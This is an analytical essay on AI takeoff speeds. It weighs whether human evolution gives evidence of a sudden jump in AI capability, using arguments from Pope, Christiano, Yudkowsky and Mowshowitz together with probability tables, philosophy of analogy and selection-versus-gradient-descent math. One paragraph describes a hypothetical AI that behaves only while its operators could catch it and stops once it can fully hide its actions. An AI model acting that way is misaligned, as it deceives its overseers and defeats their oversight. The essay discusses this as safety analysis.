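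Christiano had written beforehand that losing the bet might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about a third. He had also warned that the bet would be weak evidence on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no trend to extend. Google DeepMind's systems had already scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal, the year before. The bet was therefore a better test of how soon AI would reach gold than of whether it would jump there.

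### What developers measure

Christiano's argument depends on developers optimising measures that track the ability people fear will jump. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* notes that researchers have mostly used narrow substitutes for intelligence, such as skill at a particular game, and may never have a true measure of it. Ngo adds that developers may know what they want and still fail to specify it in training. They might train an AI on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope the skills carry over to others, as happened with GPT-3. Predicting the next word would be like strength in the invented apes, and an ability such as long-range planning would be like copying. Prediction error could fall steadily while planning stayed flat for years and then improved suddenly.

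Christiano grants that something like this often happens while SGD trains a single network, but he denies that it happens across the AI field. Many groups work on many abilities, and if an ability is valuable, somebody will probably try to improve it directly. Ngo also notes that people can make up for an AI's weaknesses, whereas an animal has to do everything for itself. An AI that is good at half of a job can therefore be useful before it can do the other half. This should make AI's usefulness rise more smoothly, though its abilities may still jump.

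The argument is strongest for abilities that companies want, such as AI research, and weaker for abilities they don't want to sell. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that can hide what it is doing from its operators. If it can hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions, it has good reason to behave, because the operators would catch it if it didn't. It loses that reason once it can hide everything. Its usefulness to customers could rise smoothly throughout, so a developer who measured only usefulness would see no jump.

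## The reply that a known cause makes the human case uninformative

Christiano explains the human jump by what selection favoured, whereas Pope thinks it came from learning that began to accumulate across generations. Pope argues that brains had always learned far faster than genes could change, but that each generation's learning was lost when it died until people could pass it on. He thinks AI development has no similar untapped source of rapid progress.

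His post *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* won one of two first prizes in a 2023 contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. It wanted arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The contest received 135 entries and each first prize was $50,000, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and they sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected.

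### Learning that dies with the learner

A fox may spend years learning which farms leave the henhouse open. That knowledge is lost when it dies, and its cubs have to start again. The cubs inherit its genes, though, and selection slightly changes the mix of genes in the population. In Pope's account, learning is therefore fast, but a species keeps only the results of selection, which is slow, from one generation to the next.

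People also die after a lifetime of learning, but they pass on some of what they learned to others. Pope compares this to knowledge distillation, a technique in which one neural network learns from the outputs of another. Each generation leaves better training data for the next, so children can build on what adults learned.

On this account, progress could speed up suddenly without any sudden change in brains. Pope thinks our ancestors' brains improved smoothly in size and efficiency, but that these improvements mattered little until learning could accumulate. He also attributes the breadth of human abilities to the growing stock of knowledge, especially science, whereas Yudkowsky thinks a few genetic changes made humans capable in many fields at once.

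Many animals learn from their parents, so it is too strong to say that only genes carry over. Pope replied in later comments that what other animals pass on soon reaches a limit, as it did for the invented apes whose stock of skills settled at 20. Each generation is better off than it would be without teaching, but the advantage stops growing. Humans are unusual because the amount they pass on keeps increasing.

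### How much faster is culture?

Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One brain makes about 1.26 billion updates in that time, which Pope rounds to 1.2 billion, while natural selection makes one. If culture keeps one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns, that is equivalent to 126,000 updates. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

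He calls his assumptions conservative, but he did not measure the share that culture keeps. The calculation also treats one brain update as worth one generation of selection. If we allow that exchange rate to vary, the formula becomes:

culture's relative speed = updates per generation × share kept ÷ number of brain updates that equal one generation of selection

The table applies it to other values, with a generation of 20 years throughout. The top row has Pope's own assumptions.

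| Brain updates per second | Share that culture keeps | Brain updates equal to one generation of selection | Culture's speed relative to genetic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 126,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 631,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 6,300 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,260 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 126 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.6 |

Culture stays far ahead even if any one of the assumptions is wrong by a factor of a hundred, but its advantage can disappear if several are wrong in the same direction.

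The hardest value to defend is how many generations of selection one brain update is worth. Pope argues that the brain probably has a better learning method than evolution, so one update should be worth more than one generation. Biologists have tried to measure the effect of selection in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) describes the geneticist Motoo Kimura's calculation of how much information a population gains when a gene variant spreads to all its members. If one animal in 1,024 has the variant at the start, the gain is ten bits, because it takes ten yes-or-no questions to pick out one possibility among 1,024. If animals with the variant have 1% more surviving young, it needs about 1,400 generations to spread to nearly every animal. The population therefore gains less than a hundredth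 of a bit per generation from that variant, though many variants can spread at the same time.

Kimura estimated that the whole genome gains at most about one bit of information per generation. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit against the physicist David MacKay, who reached a different result for species that reproduce sexually. Worden grants that both results depend on the choice of model. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit on the gain per generation. They also find that selection needs the smallest fitness differences per bit when it acts weakly on each site in the genome.

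Suppose selection gains one bit per generation and a brain update is also worth one bit. Under Pope's assumptions, each generation then adds 126,000 bits to culture, about as much as a computer uses to store 2,600 words of plain English. That is a short text, but all of it has to be new knowledge, because anything children relearn from their parents adds nothing to the total.

Bits also don't measure how useful information is. Someone who memorises the cracks in a cave wall gains a lot of information but no practical ability. A gene variant that lets adults digest milk may take only a few bits, yet help feed a whole population. So even with a reliable ratio in bits, we would not know how much faster culture increases a species' abilities.

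### A faster rate need not arrive suddenly

Pope's calculation compares two rates, so at most it shows an acceleration. How abrupt the acceleration was depends on how quickly the share of people's learning that culture retained grew. On his other assumptions, culture overtakes genetic change once that share reaches one part in 1.26 billion. The share must then double about 17 times to reach one part in ten thousand. If it doubled every thousand generations, this would take some 340,000 years, slightly longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. Even a change that slow would look abrupt on the scale of life's history.

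Pope later wrote that cultural transmission released about nine orders of magnitude (a billion times) more optimisation power. That figure matches the number of updates a brain makes, so it includes learning that was lost between generations. By his own estimate of those losses, the learning that began to accumulate gave culture an advantage of about five orders of magnitude over genetic change.

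### What an AI developer would have to do

Pope lists three things that a developer would have to do for an AI to make a sharp left turn for the same reasons as humans:

1. Deliberately build an obvious inner optimiser whose own training objective does not mention human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or correction from the outer process.

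Pope uses "inner optimiser" to mean the rules by which a brain learns, not the intelligence or values that result. A brain learns by predicting what its senses will report and by seeking rewards. Neither aim includes the number of descendants an animal leaves, which is what selection acts on. Descendants come too late and too rarely to teach a brain much, so evolution made sex rewarding. Evolution also cannot correct a person whose learning goes wrong, whereas developers can check on an AI as often as they like. Pope suggests that anyone worried about accidentally building a system with such an inner optimiser should look for a part that updates itself about a billion times as often as the process meant to train it.

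The lack of human values in the objective and the lack of supervision help explain why people's goals diverged from what evolution selected for. They are on the list because a sharp left turn includes a failure of alignment as well as a gain in ability. They do little to explain the speed of the change, which Pope attributes to the gap in optimisation power and the repeated loss of learning.

The list omits that loss. If an inner process were a billion times as powerful as the outer one and always kept everything it learned, progress would be fast from the start, with no reason to speed up suddenly. Progress speeds up suddenly only if the process first loses most of what it learns and then stops losing it. A developer who found an easy way to keep that learning might therefore cause a jump in ability, even in a closely supervised system.

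Pope doubts that AI development contains any such waste. Developers put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result. *A lens on the sharp left turn* compares this to "a single, continuous lifetime". We cannot learn from the history of apes whether developers waste as little as he thinks, because that is a factual question about AI.

### The cars with landmines for hubcaps

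Pope illustrates his rule of inference with a story about engineers who want to build very reliable cars. None of their prototypes can yet carry as much as one strong person, and none has caught fire. Someone warns that more powerful versions will tend to explode, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers discover that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and fitted its cars with live landmines instead of hubcaps.

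Pope thinks the engineers can learn essentially nothing from this, except not to take advice from space clowns. Building cars does not generally cause explosions, and the engineers can leave out the mines. They might even do worse by studying the crashes. If they noticed the flying fragments and put armour between the driver and the wheels, the armour would not stop a fuel tank from catching fire.

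He reasons the same way about evolution. If we know what caused the human jump and AI development lacks that cause, he sees "no reason to reference evolution at all" in forecasts of how fast AI will advance. He rules out even using it to illustrate how a jump might happen.

The cars would have exploded on the landmines whether or not their fuel tanks leaked, so the explosions aren't useful evidence about the tanks. The tanks could still be unsafe, and the engineers still have to test them. Similarly, Pope's argument would remove one reason to expect a jump in AI progress, but it wouldn't provide a reason to expect smooth progress.

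The story also makes both of his conditions easy to accept. Anyone who finds a landmine on a wheel knows why the car exploded and can easily check whether another car has one. Nobody can inspect the human past that directly, or rerun it without culture. Mowshowitz also disputes the story's moral, arguing in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that the clowns' behaviour would tell us something about carmakers in general.

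### The fast takeoffs that he allows

Pope still describes two ways AI progress could speed up greatly, both involving feedback from one training run to the next. AI systems might contribute to AI research, in which case progress would speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They might also seek out new training data that makes them more capable. His example is an AI that improves at bioengineering by running its own cycle of experiments far faster than human scientists could.

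An AI that gathers its own data resembles human culture fairly closely, since both improve the material the next learner learns from. An AI that does AI research resembles it less, because people have never been able to redesign their own brains. Pope expects either route to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly introduce a process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects the gains to be less general, since an AI would still need new data from each new field.

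He therefore thinks forecasters should study these routes by experimenting on present AI systems. His forecast that the routes would be less abrupt than the human jump needs evidence from AI, because his argument about evolution only removes the human case as a comparison.

### A claim about causes and a claim about evidence

Pope claims that the human jump came from learning that had been going to waste, and that AI development has no comparable waste. From this he concludes that the human jump should not change anyone's forecast of AI. A reader could accept his account of human history and still think that AI systems waste a great deal of learning. It is also possible to agree that the human case would be uninformative if its cause were known and absent from AI, but deny that anyone knows the cause.

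In the 2023 post, Pope wrote that once we know about the wasted learning, we can easily predict the human jump and have nothing else to explain. In later comments, he made the weaker claim that the waste was necessary for the jump but that other factors also mattered, such as a favourable environment, a habit of paying attention to other members of the species, and not living entirely in water.

If the human jump required the waste, an AI without that waste cannot jump in the same way. But the jump is still evidence about other causes unless it was nearly certain to happen without them. If it also required a threshold in reasoning ability, for example, its occurrence is some evidence that such thresholds exist. An AI might reach one and combine the resulting ability with an advantage that our ancestors lacked.

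Pope also narrows his claim in the comments, where he writes that human evolution provides "little evidence" for sudden gains in AI, rather than the "no evidence" of the post's title. He grants that the human case shows that human-level intelligence is possible and that more optimisation brings faster progress, but he thinks both lessons are too obvious to change a forecast. He objects to using the human jump as evidence for a similar jump in AI, and to attempts to save the comparison by changing its parts, such as by replacing evolution with programmers.

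Evidence from fossils, tools and genes would weaken his account of human history if it showed that people became much better at solving problems on their own before they passed on much more knowledge, and that this improvement alone gave them most of their new power. The account would also be weaker if culture had accumulated no faster than useful genetic change during the period when human abilities grew rapidly.

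A discovery in AI could undermine the other half of the claim about causes without changing the account of human history. Suppose a small change let AI systems keep large amounts of learning they had been discarding, and their abilities then rose far faster than before. Pope would have been wrong about AI even though he was right about humans, and the human case would have been a good guide.

Different findings could weaken the claim about evidence. If other species had also been able to pass on a growing stock of knowledge for long periods without making a similar jump, the human jump must have needed something more, and forecasters would have to ask whether AI could have it too. A sudden gain in AI would count against Pope only if it came from neither of the feedback routes he allows. If it also involved no unused learning, it would suggest that jumps have a more general cause, which the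 human case might have revealed.

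## When one case is evidence about another

Mowshowitz grants that Pope found real differences between evolution and AI development, including some he had not considered. But he thinks such differences usually weaken an inference without invalidating it, so the human jump should still count as some evidence about AI progress.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* describes an imagined history in which civilisation took millions of years to develop, abilities grew steadily, and people mostly tried to spread their genes. It argues that people in that world would be crazy to expect the same of AI as we do. If a slow rise would have made a jump in AI seem less likely, the fast rise that happened must make it seem more likely. This step is sound, because someone who would lower an estimate after one result of a test must be willing to raise it after the other. Otherwise,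 they might as well lower it before running the test.

Pope replied that the imagined slow world is almost impossible. He argues that human ability jumped when learning that used to be lost at each death began to accumulate. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the original version of his post, he writes that such a two-level process "would necessarily experience a sharp left turn" once each learner could build on the progress of the one before. On this account, the jump was nearly certain whether or not other optimisation processes tend to jump, so it is not evidence for either view. He says that seeing the slow world would break almost all his models of how such processes gain ability, and that his forecast for AI would then depend on the models that replaced them.

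### The dispute in numbers

Let G be the claim that optimisation processes in general tend to produce jumps, and suppose that someone who knew nothing about humans would give it a probability of 0.3. The likelihood ratio determines how far the human jump should raise that probability. This ratio is the probability of the jump if G is true, divided by its probability if G is false.

As Pope reads him, Soares treats the human jump as nearly certain if G is true and nearly impossible if it is false. With probabilities of 1 and 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 20, and G rises to 0.90:

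0.3 × 1 ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.90

Pope thinks the human jump was nearly certain whether or not G is true. If its probability is 1 in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of G stays at 0.3. Someone who gives Pope's account a 70% probability and otherwise agrees with Soares would put the probability of a human jump without G at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715. The probability of G would then rise only to 0.37.

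AI might progress smoothly even if G is true, and it might jump for reasons specific to AI even if G is false, so a forecast about AI also needs the chance of a jump in each case. The last column of the table uses 0.6 if G is true and 0.2 if it is false.

| View of the human jump | Its probability without G | Probability of G afterwards | Chance of a jump in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, as Pope reads him | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
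| Pope | 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 70% credence in Pope's account | 0.715 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

These inputs are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. The forecasts differ less than the probabilities of G do, because the human case affects the forecast only through G. Nothing we learn about our ancestors could move this forecast below 0.2 or above 0.6.

With slightly less extreme numbers, Mowshowitz and Pope can both be right. Suppose the human jump had a probability of 0.95 if G is true and 0.90 if it is false. A slow rise would then have lowered the probability of G from 0.30 to 0.18, and the chance of a jump in AI from 0.32 to 0.27. The fast rise raises the probability of G only to 0.31 and leaves the AI forecast at 0.32. Mowshowitz is right that the two histories should lead to different forecasts, but nearly all of the difference comes from the slow rise, which was very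 unlikely to happen.

The 70% in the table also has to be a credence from before taking the human jump into account. Pope's account made the jump certain, so the jump is evidence for it and raises that credence from 70% to 87%. If someone is 70% confident after taking the jump into account, G should be about 0.48 and the chance of a jump in AI 0.39. Nobody formed a view of Pope's account before knowing that humans had taken over the planet, so it is hard to tell whether a person's 70% already includes this evidence.

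### Doubts about the cause

Pope's rule for setting evolution aside first requires that we understand the mechanism behind the human jump. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply, argues that we don't. In its thought experiment, a human ancestor who exactly repeats a certain string of 128 bits can cast a spell and gains a 50% fitness advantage. Our ancestors might have been able to pass on far more than 128 bits and still have lacked the right ones. The jump would then come from finding the string, with no change in how much parents could teach. Such a world is more prone to sudden change than the one Pope describes, and according to the reply, nobody knows enough to rule out something like it.

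The same reply warns against inferring the cause of the jump from how people differ from apes today. Chihuahuas are far more loyal and harmless than wolves, but nobody thinks their ancestors had unused loyalty and harmlessness. Culture has shaped human genes for some ten thousand generations, so children's talent for learning from adults may be a result of the jump, whether or not it also helped cause it.

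If these doubts cut someone's credence in Pope's account to 30%, the probability of G rises to 0.56 and the chance of a jump in AI to 0.42. But this assumes that a human jump would have been very unlikely if both G and Pope's account were false. Christiano's changing target or a lucky string could also have produced a jump without G. The calculation uses the overall chance of a human jump without G, so we don't have to know which explanation is true. Doubting Pope's account lowers that chance only if the rival explanations make a jump less likely than his does.

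One commenter on Pope's post counts two human jumps: first people became far more capable than other members of the human family, then farming societies became far more capable than other human groups. The commenter thinks Pope explains only the first, and suspects that the second depended on general facts about human intelligence. If a second jump is twice as probable when G is true, it raises the 0.37 in the table to 0.55. If the second jump happened because more people were passing on more knowledge, Pope's account already explains it and it adds no new evidence.

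### How a known cause screens off its effect

A smoke alarm going off in a kitchen is evidence of a fire. If the cook then finds burnt toast under the alarm, the chance of a fire goes back to what it was before the noise, because the toast would have set off the alarm with or without a fire. Philosophers say that the toast screens off the alarm from the fire. Pope thinks the waste of learning screens off the human jump from G in the same way.

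In a later exchange of comments, Mowshowitz accepted part of this. He agrees that if evolution was bound to produce the jump, people should discuss the mechanisms that made it inevitable and stop citing the jump. But he thinks people talk about evolution because those mechanisms aren't obvious to most people until they see the result. Someone can therefore see from the human case that learning may go to waste and then start to accumulate. Once they have drawn that lesson, citing the case again would count the same evidence twice.

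Even when we know what caused something, that cause can be evidence about other cases. Burnt toast is a sign of a careless cook, who is more likely to start a fire another day. Similarly, we can ask why natural selection left so much learning to be lost when individuals died. If processes without foresight often produce such waste, then finding it in evolution makes it more likely in AI too. But if it happened only because bodies die and genes cannot record what brains learn, AI developers have little reason to worry about it.

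Mowshowitz raised this kind of objection to the story of the exploding cars, arguing that the clowns' conduct is evidence about other carmakers. Pope replied that evolution is not an organisation and does not choose designs for the reasons that people in organisations do, so its failures are no evidence about theirs. That rules out one possible shared cause, but selection and AI researchers might still leave waste for the same reason, for example because an existing method works well enough.

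### How the wording of the claim decides the result

Pope rejects G as an explanation of the human jump, but his own explanation also implies a general claim (R) that a sudden gain follows when a fast process escapes the limits of a slow one. R applies to far fewer cases than G does, and the human jump supports R even if Pope is right about everything.

Suppose R starts with a probability of 0.5, and the human jump was certain if R is true but had a 0.2 chance if R is false. The jump then raises the probability of R to 0.83. What this means for AI depends on whether AI development contains a fast process that something is holding back. We can assume that the chance of a jump in AI is 0.9 if such a process exists and R is true, and 0.2 otherwise.

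| Chance that AI has such a process | AI forecast before the human case | AI forecast after it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The same human history changes the forecast by about one percentage point in the first row and about twelve in the second. Pope belongs in the first row because he thinks AI developers waste very little. Someone could accept everything he says about apes and still belong in the second row, if they think AI systems waste most of what they could learn.

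The claim can also be too broad or too narrow to be useful. Everyone already knows that things sometimes change suddenly, so the human jump cannot make that more probable. A claim about primates whose young learn from their elders may well be true, but it does not cover AI. For the human case to affect a forecast, the claim has to cover both humans and AI, and people must have had some reason to doubt it before looking at humans. They should also choose the wording before seeing what it implies for AI, or each side can pick the version that suits it.

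### What philosophers ask of an analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument by analogy as one that starts from known similarities between a source and a target and infers a further similarity. In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that, like Earth, the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that living creatures might inhabit them. In the argument about AI, human evolution is the source, AI development is the target, and a jump in progress is the further similarity.

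Counting similarities does not tell us how strong such an argument is. One example in the encyclopedia compares swans with line segments. Being the same colour as another swan follows the same logical rules as being the same length as another line, such as the rule that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so. Likewise, evolution and AI training both involve many small changes, but this similarity matters only if small changes had something to do with the human jump.

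The philosopher Mary Hesse turned this point about relevance into a condition. She held that a good scientific analogy has three features:

1. The source and the target share properties that people can observe without a theory.
2. In the source, the shared properties are causally connected to the one being inferred, and there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could exist in the target.
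3. Nobody has shown that the target lacks the properties and causes that are essential in the source.

According to the encyclopedia, the first condition is too strict, since physicists have learned much from systems that share only their mathematics. The argument from evolution also relies on a shared structure, so it would probably fail this condition, but that failure would not weaken it much.

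The second condition is harder for Yudkowsky to meet. He has to show that steady selection for intelligence led to a sudden gain in it in human history. Christiano thinks selection was not steadily favouring the relevant abilities, and Pope thinks the gain came from culture. If either is right, the similarity Yudkowsky points to did not cause the jump.

Pope relies on something like the third condition, because he claims that AI lacks an essential part of what caused the human jump. Mowshowitz disputes which items on Pope's list are essential. He argues that it makes no physical difference whether anyone meant to build the inner optimiser, and that the optimiser might only need to be better than the outer process at the relevant task, not billions of times more powerful. Pope replies that his list covers only jumps with the same cause as the human one.

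Mowshowitz is right about intention, which evolution did not have either. But the ratio is a matter of degree. In Pope's calculation, a ratio of a thousand would still speed up progress, though much less than a ratio of a billion. AI's lack of a billionfold ratio is therefore a reason to expect a smaller acceleration. We would have a reason to expect none from this cause if AI wasted nothing at all.

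Another philosopher, Paul Bartha, proposed a looser standard in *By Parallel Reasoning*. An argument by analogy should state exactly how the shared features connect to the conclusion in the source case, whether through causes, statistics or a mathematical proof. There should also be some reason to think the same connection could hold more widely, and no critical difference that would break it. An argument that meets this standard makes its conclusion plausible.

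"Plausible" can mean that a conclusion has some definite probability, or only that it deserves investigation. Benjamin Franklin's prediction about lightning was plausible in the second sense. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" studied in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal rods attracted the fluid, so he thought they might also attract lightning, and he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Similarly, the human jump can make a jump in AI worth investigating without establishing how probable it is.

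*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) discusses the philosopher John Norton's more radical view that people should stop looking for a universal pattern that all good analogies follow. Norton argues that each good analogy rests on a particular fact about the two cases, which he calls the fact of analogy. In Pope's account, that fact would be that both evolution and AI development contain a fast learner that loses most of what it learns. The argument would then depend on whether this is true, not on how similar selection and gradient descent are in other ways.

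### Extrapolating from a mechanism

Scientists who test chemicals on animals face a similar problem. Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, calls it the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To know that rats are a good guide to people, we have to know that the chemical works the same way in both. But if we already know how it works in people, we don't need to test it on rats.

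Steel's solution is to trace the mechanism in the animal and then compare it with the human one only at the stages where they are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould that easily causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. In both animals, the liver turns aflatoxin into a substance that damages DNA, but mouse livers quickly neutralise that substance. Human livers, like rat livers, are much worse at this, so rats are the better guide to humans. Researchers could find this out by studying liver cells, without waiting to see who got cancer. They could also skip some of the earlier stages, because an early difference that matters should also show up later.

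In Pope's account of human history, a fast learner lost most of what it learned, then gained a way to keep more of it, and its abilities then grew rapidly. AI is most likely to differ in how much of its learning it loses. Researchers can measure how much of what an AI system learns in use remains available to it or its successors. They can also improve a small system's memory and see how much its abilities grow, without waiting for a jump in the most advanced systems.

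This avoids circular reasoning about whether the mechanism exists in AI, but not about how large a jump it would cause. The size of the jump depends on how strongly ability responds when an AI keeps more of what it learns, which researchers have to measure in AI. Once they have, the human figure adds little. Human history is most useful before those measurements, when it can suggest which stage to examine.

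### Which parts of a causal model carry over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give exact rules for applying the results of an experiment in one population to another. They start with a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and mark every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. They assume that every unmarked variable depends on its causes in the same way in both populations.

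They use Los Angeles and New York as an example. Suppose a trial in Los Angeles finds that a treatment cures 10% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. If 30% of the patients there are older, the treatment cures 19% overall. In New York, where 60% are older, the researchers can keep the cure rate for each age group and change only the mix of ages, which gives 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% = 28%. This avoids repeating the trial, but it assumes that each age group has the same cure rate in both cities.

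The calculation changes if the researchers know patients' language skills but not their ages. If New Yorkers score higher because they are older, the cure rate needs adjusting. But they might be no older and have learned the language sooner, and then the 19% from Los Angeles applies unchanged. The researchers cannot tell which is true from the scores alone, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability (whether a result carries over) "a causal, not statistical notion".

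In a simple diagram of the human jump, how fast knowledge grows depends on how fast individuals learn and what share of that learning others keep. The growth of knowledge then affects people's power over the world. Pope would mark the share, since he thinks AI developers already keep almost all of what is learned. If nothing else were marked, we could take the rule for how knowledge grows from human history and apply it to the share measured in AI, just as the researchers used New York's ages.

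But nobody varied how much early people could teach their children and recorded what followed, as researchers would in a trial, so the rule for how knowledge grows comes mostly from theory. The power that knowledge brings may also need a mark, because people had hands and could work together from the start. Someone who marks every variable can carry nothing over from the human case and has to study AI from scratch.

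Pope's objection involves more than marks, because he thinks the two diagrams have different arrows. Only the AI diagram would have an arrow from a system's own research to the way later systems learn. Pearl and Bareinboim's basic method assumes that both populations share one diagram, and they leave some kinds of structural difference to more elaborate methods.

Pope argues that a law can hold for both evolution and AI and still lead to different results. His example is that more optimisation power brings faster progress. In evolution, culture released much of that power at once. In AI, he thinks the same law predicts only that larger training runs will keep bringing the gains they already bring. Mowshowitz agrees that people should compare causal models rather than how closely the cases resemble each other, and thinks his remaining disagreement with Pope is mostly about what those models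 contain.

### Tests for a sound inference

Pope does draw some lessons about AI from humans. Brains learn without gradient descent, so he infers that other learning methods can compete with it, at least in networks that resemble brains. Brains also need much less data than GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, so he infers that more data-efficient designs exist. Mowshowitz complains that Pope often cites such parallels when they favour optimism about AI, although it would be easy to list differences there too. Pope answers that brains and AI systems have parts that do similar work, whereas the parts of evolution play a different role because it operates on two levels.

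Five tests can be applied to these inferences and to the one from the human jump:

1. Would the human observation have been less likely if the general claim were false?
2. Is there evidence for its cause apart from the observation itself?
3. Does AI have the features that this cause depends on?
4. Does AI have other causes that could strengthen the effect or cancel it?
5. Would the person accept the same reasoning if it led to the opposite forecast?

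The inference about data passes easily because its conclusion is only that learning from less data is possible. A working brain proves that, however the brain came about, so the second and fourth tests hardly matter. The third matters only if the question is whether a design that runs on computer chips could do the same. But if Pope used brains to predict when AI will learn from less data, or how suddenly, his inference would have to pass all five tests.

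Yudkowsky's use of the human jump is weakest on the first and third tests, for the reasons Christiano and Pope give. Pope's reply is weakest on the second, because part of his evidence that learning was wasted is the speed of the rise, which the waste is meant to explain. The fourth test is a problem for both arguments, because AI systems can copy themselves and help design their successors, and no ape could do either.

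## How far natural selection and gradient descent are alike

Mutations arise whether or not they help, but a population's average traits tend to move in whatever direction raises fitness. Biologists describe this movement with equations that closely resemble the rule for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and several researchers have proved that simplified forms of evolution follow the same path as SGD. These proofs give only limited support for using human evolution to predict a jump in AI progress, because they describe how a process moves from one design to the next, while a jump also depends on how fast the process moves and what it finds on the way.

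### The shared equations

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is one individual's value for some trait, such as length, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average over one generation. An individual's relative fitness, w, is its number of surviving young divided by the average number. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more young. Δz is the average trait value of a parent's young minus the parent's own value, and E(w Δz) is the average of Δz across parents, weighted by fitness.

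Suppose four lizards of an all-female species are 8, 9, 11 and 12 centimetres long, an average of 10, and leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 young respectively. If all the young grow to their mother's length, they measure 9, 11, 12 and 12. Their average is 11, so the covariance term is 1 centimetre. But the long lizards may owe most of their length to good feeding. If the young inherit only 30% of their mother's difference from the average, they grow to 9.7, 10.3, 10.6 and 10.6. The second term is then −0.7, and the average rises by only 0.3.

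Breeders use the equation R = h²S to predict R, the change in a trait's average over one generation. The selection differential, S, is the difference between the parents' average and the population's average, counting each parent once for each of its offspring. The heritability, h², is the share of that difference that the offspring inherit. If a trait has a heritability of 0.3 and the selection differential is half a standard deviation, the average rises by 0.15 standard deviations a generation and takes about seven generations to rise by one standard deviation.

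The biologist Russell Lande extended this to several traits at once:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Now z̄ is a list of average traits, and W̄ is the population's average fitness. The gradient, ∇ ln W̄, lists how fast the logarithm of average fitness rises as each average trait increases. G is a table of how much individuals differ genetically in each trait and how much those differences vary together across traits. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, derives an equation of this form from Price's. The derivation assumes that young resemble their parents on average and that fitness is nearly linear over the range of traits in the population. In the breeders' example, the genetic variance is 0.3 and the gradient is 0.5, so their product is again 0.15.

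The SGD rule has the same shape:

Δθ = −η ∇L

θ is the list of network parameters, L is the network's error on a random sample of data, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The minus sign appears because training lowers error, whereas selection raises fitness.

The main difference is between η and G. Engineers choose η, the learning rate, but G depends on how the members of a population happen to vary. Suppose a second trait brings no benefit but has a genetic covariance of 0.2 with the trait in the breeders' example. It still rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 standard deviations a generation. Plain SGD, by contrast, does not change a parameter whose slope is zero. Christiano's account of human evolution relies on such side effects. He thinks our ancestors became capable of science because the skills it requires overlapped with skills that selection favoured.

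### What the proofs cover

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits selection and SGD into a single formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force, f, is usually a slope, and the metric, M, rescales it, as G does for selection and η does for SGD. The bias, b, covers other steady changes, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise with an average of zero. Newton's method for finding the top of a curve and Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities, also fit the equation.

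Frank obtains the formula by rearranging the Price equation and states that it is "not an empirical hypothesis". A company's change in profit equals its change in revenue minus its change in costs, but an investor cannot use this to predict whether profits will jump. Similarly, a process that fits Frank's formula may progress suddenly or gradually. Nobody expects a leap in intelligence from the way *E. coli* bacteria swim, yet the commenter faul_sname notes in a reply to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023) that it approximates gradient descent. The bacteria swim straight for longer when there is more food around, and otherwise tumble into a new direction.

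Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, study a rule that mutates a single network by adding a small random number to every parameter. If the error falls, the rule keeps the change. If the error rises, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the rise gets larger. They prove that, in the limit of very small mutations, the average of many runs follows gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation to one parameter and β sets how strictly the rule rejects harmful changes. Each individual run wanders randomly around this path.

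The researchers also tested a stricter version, which rejects every change that raises the error, by training a network with 7,489 parameters to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 100 runs was almost the same network that gradient descent produced. With larger mutations, the two methods no longer match, though the network may still learn. If the mutations are too large, it makes no progress in any practical time.

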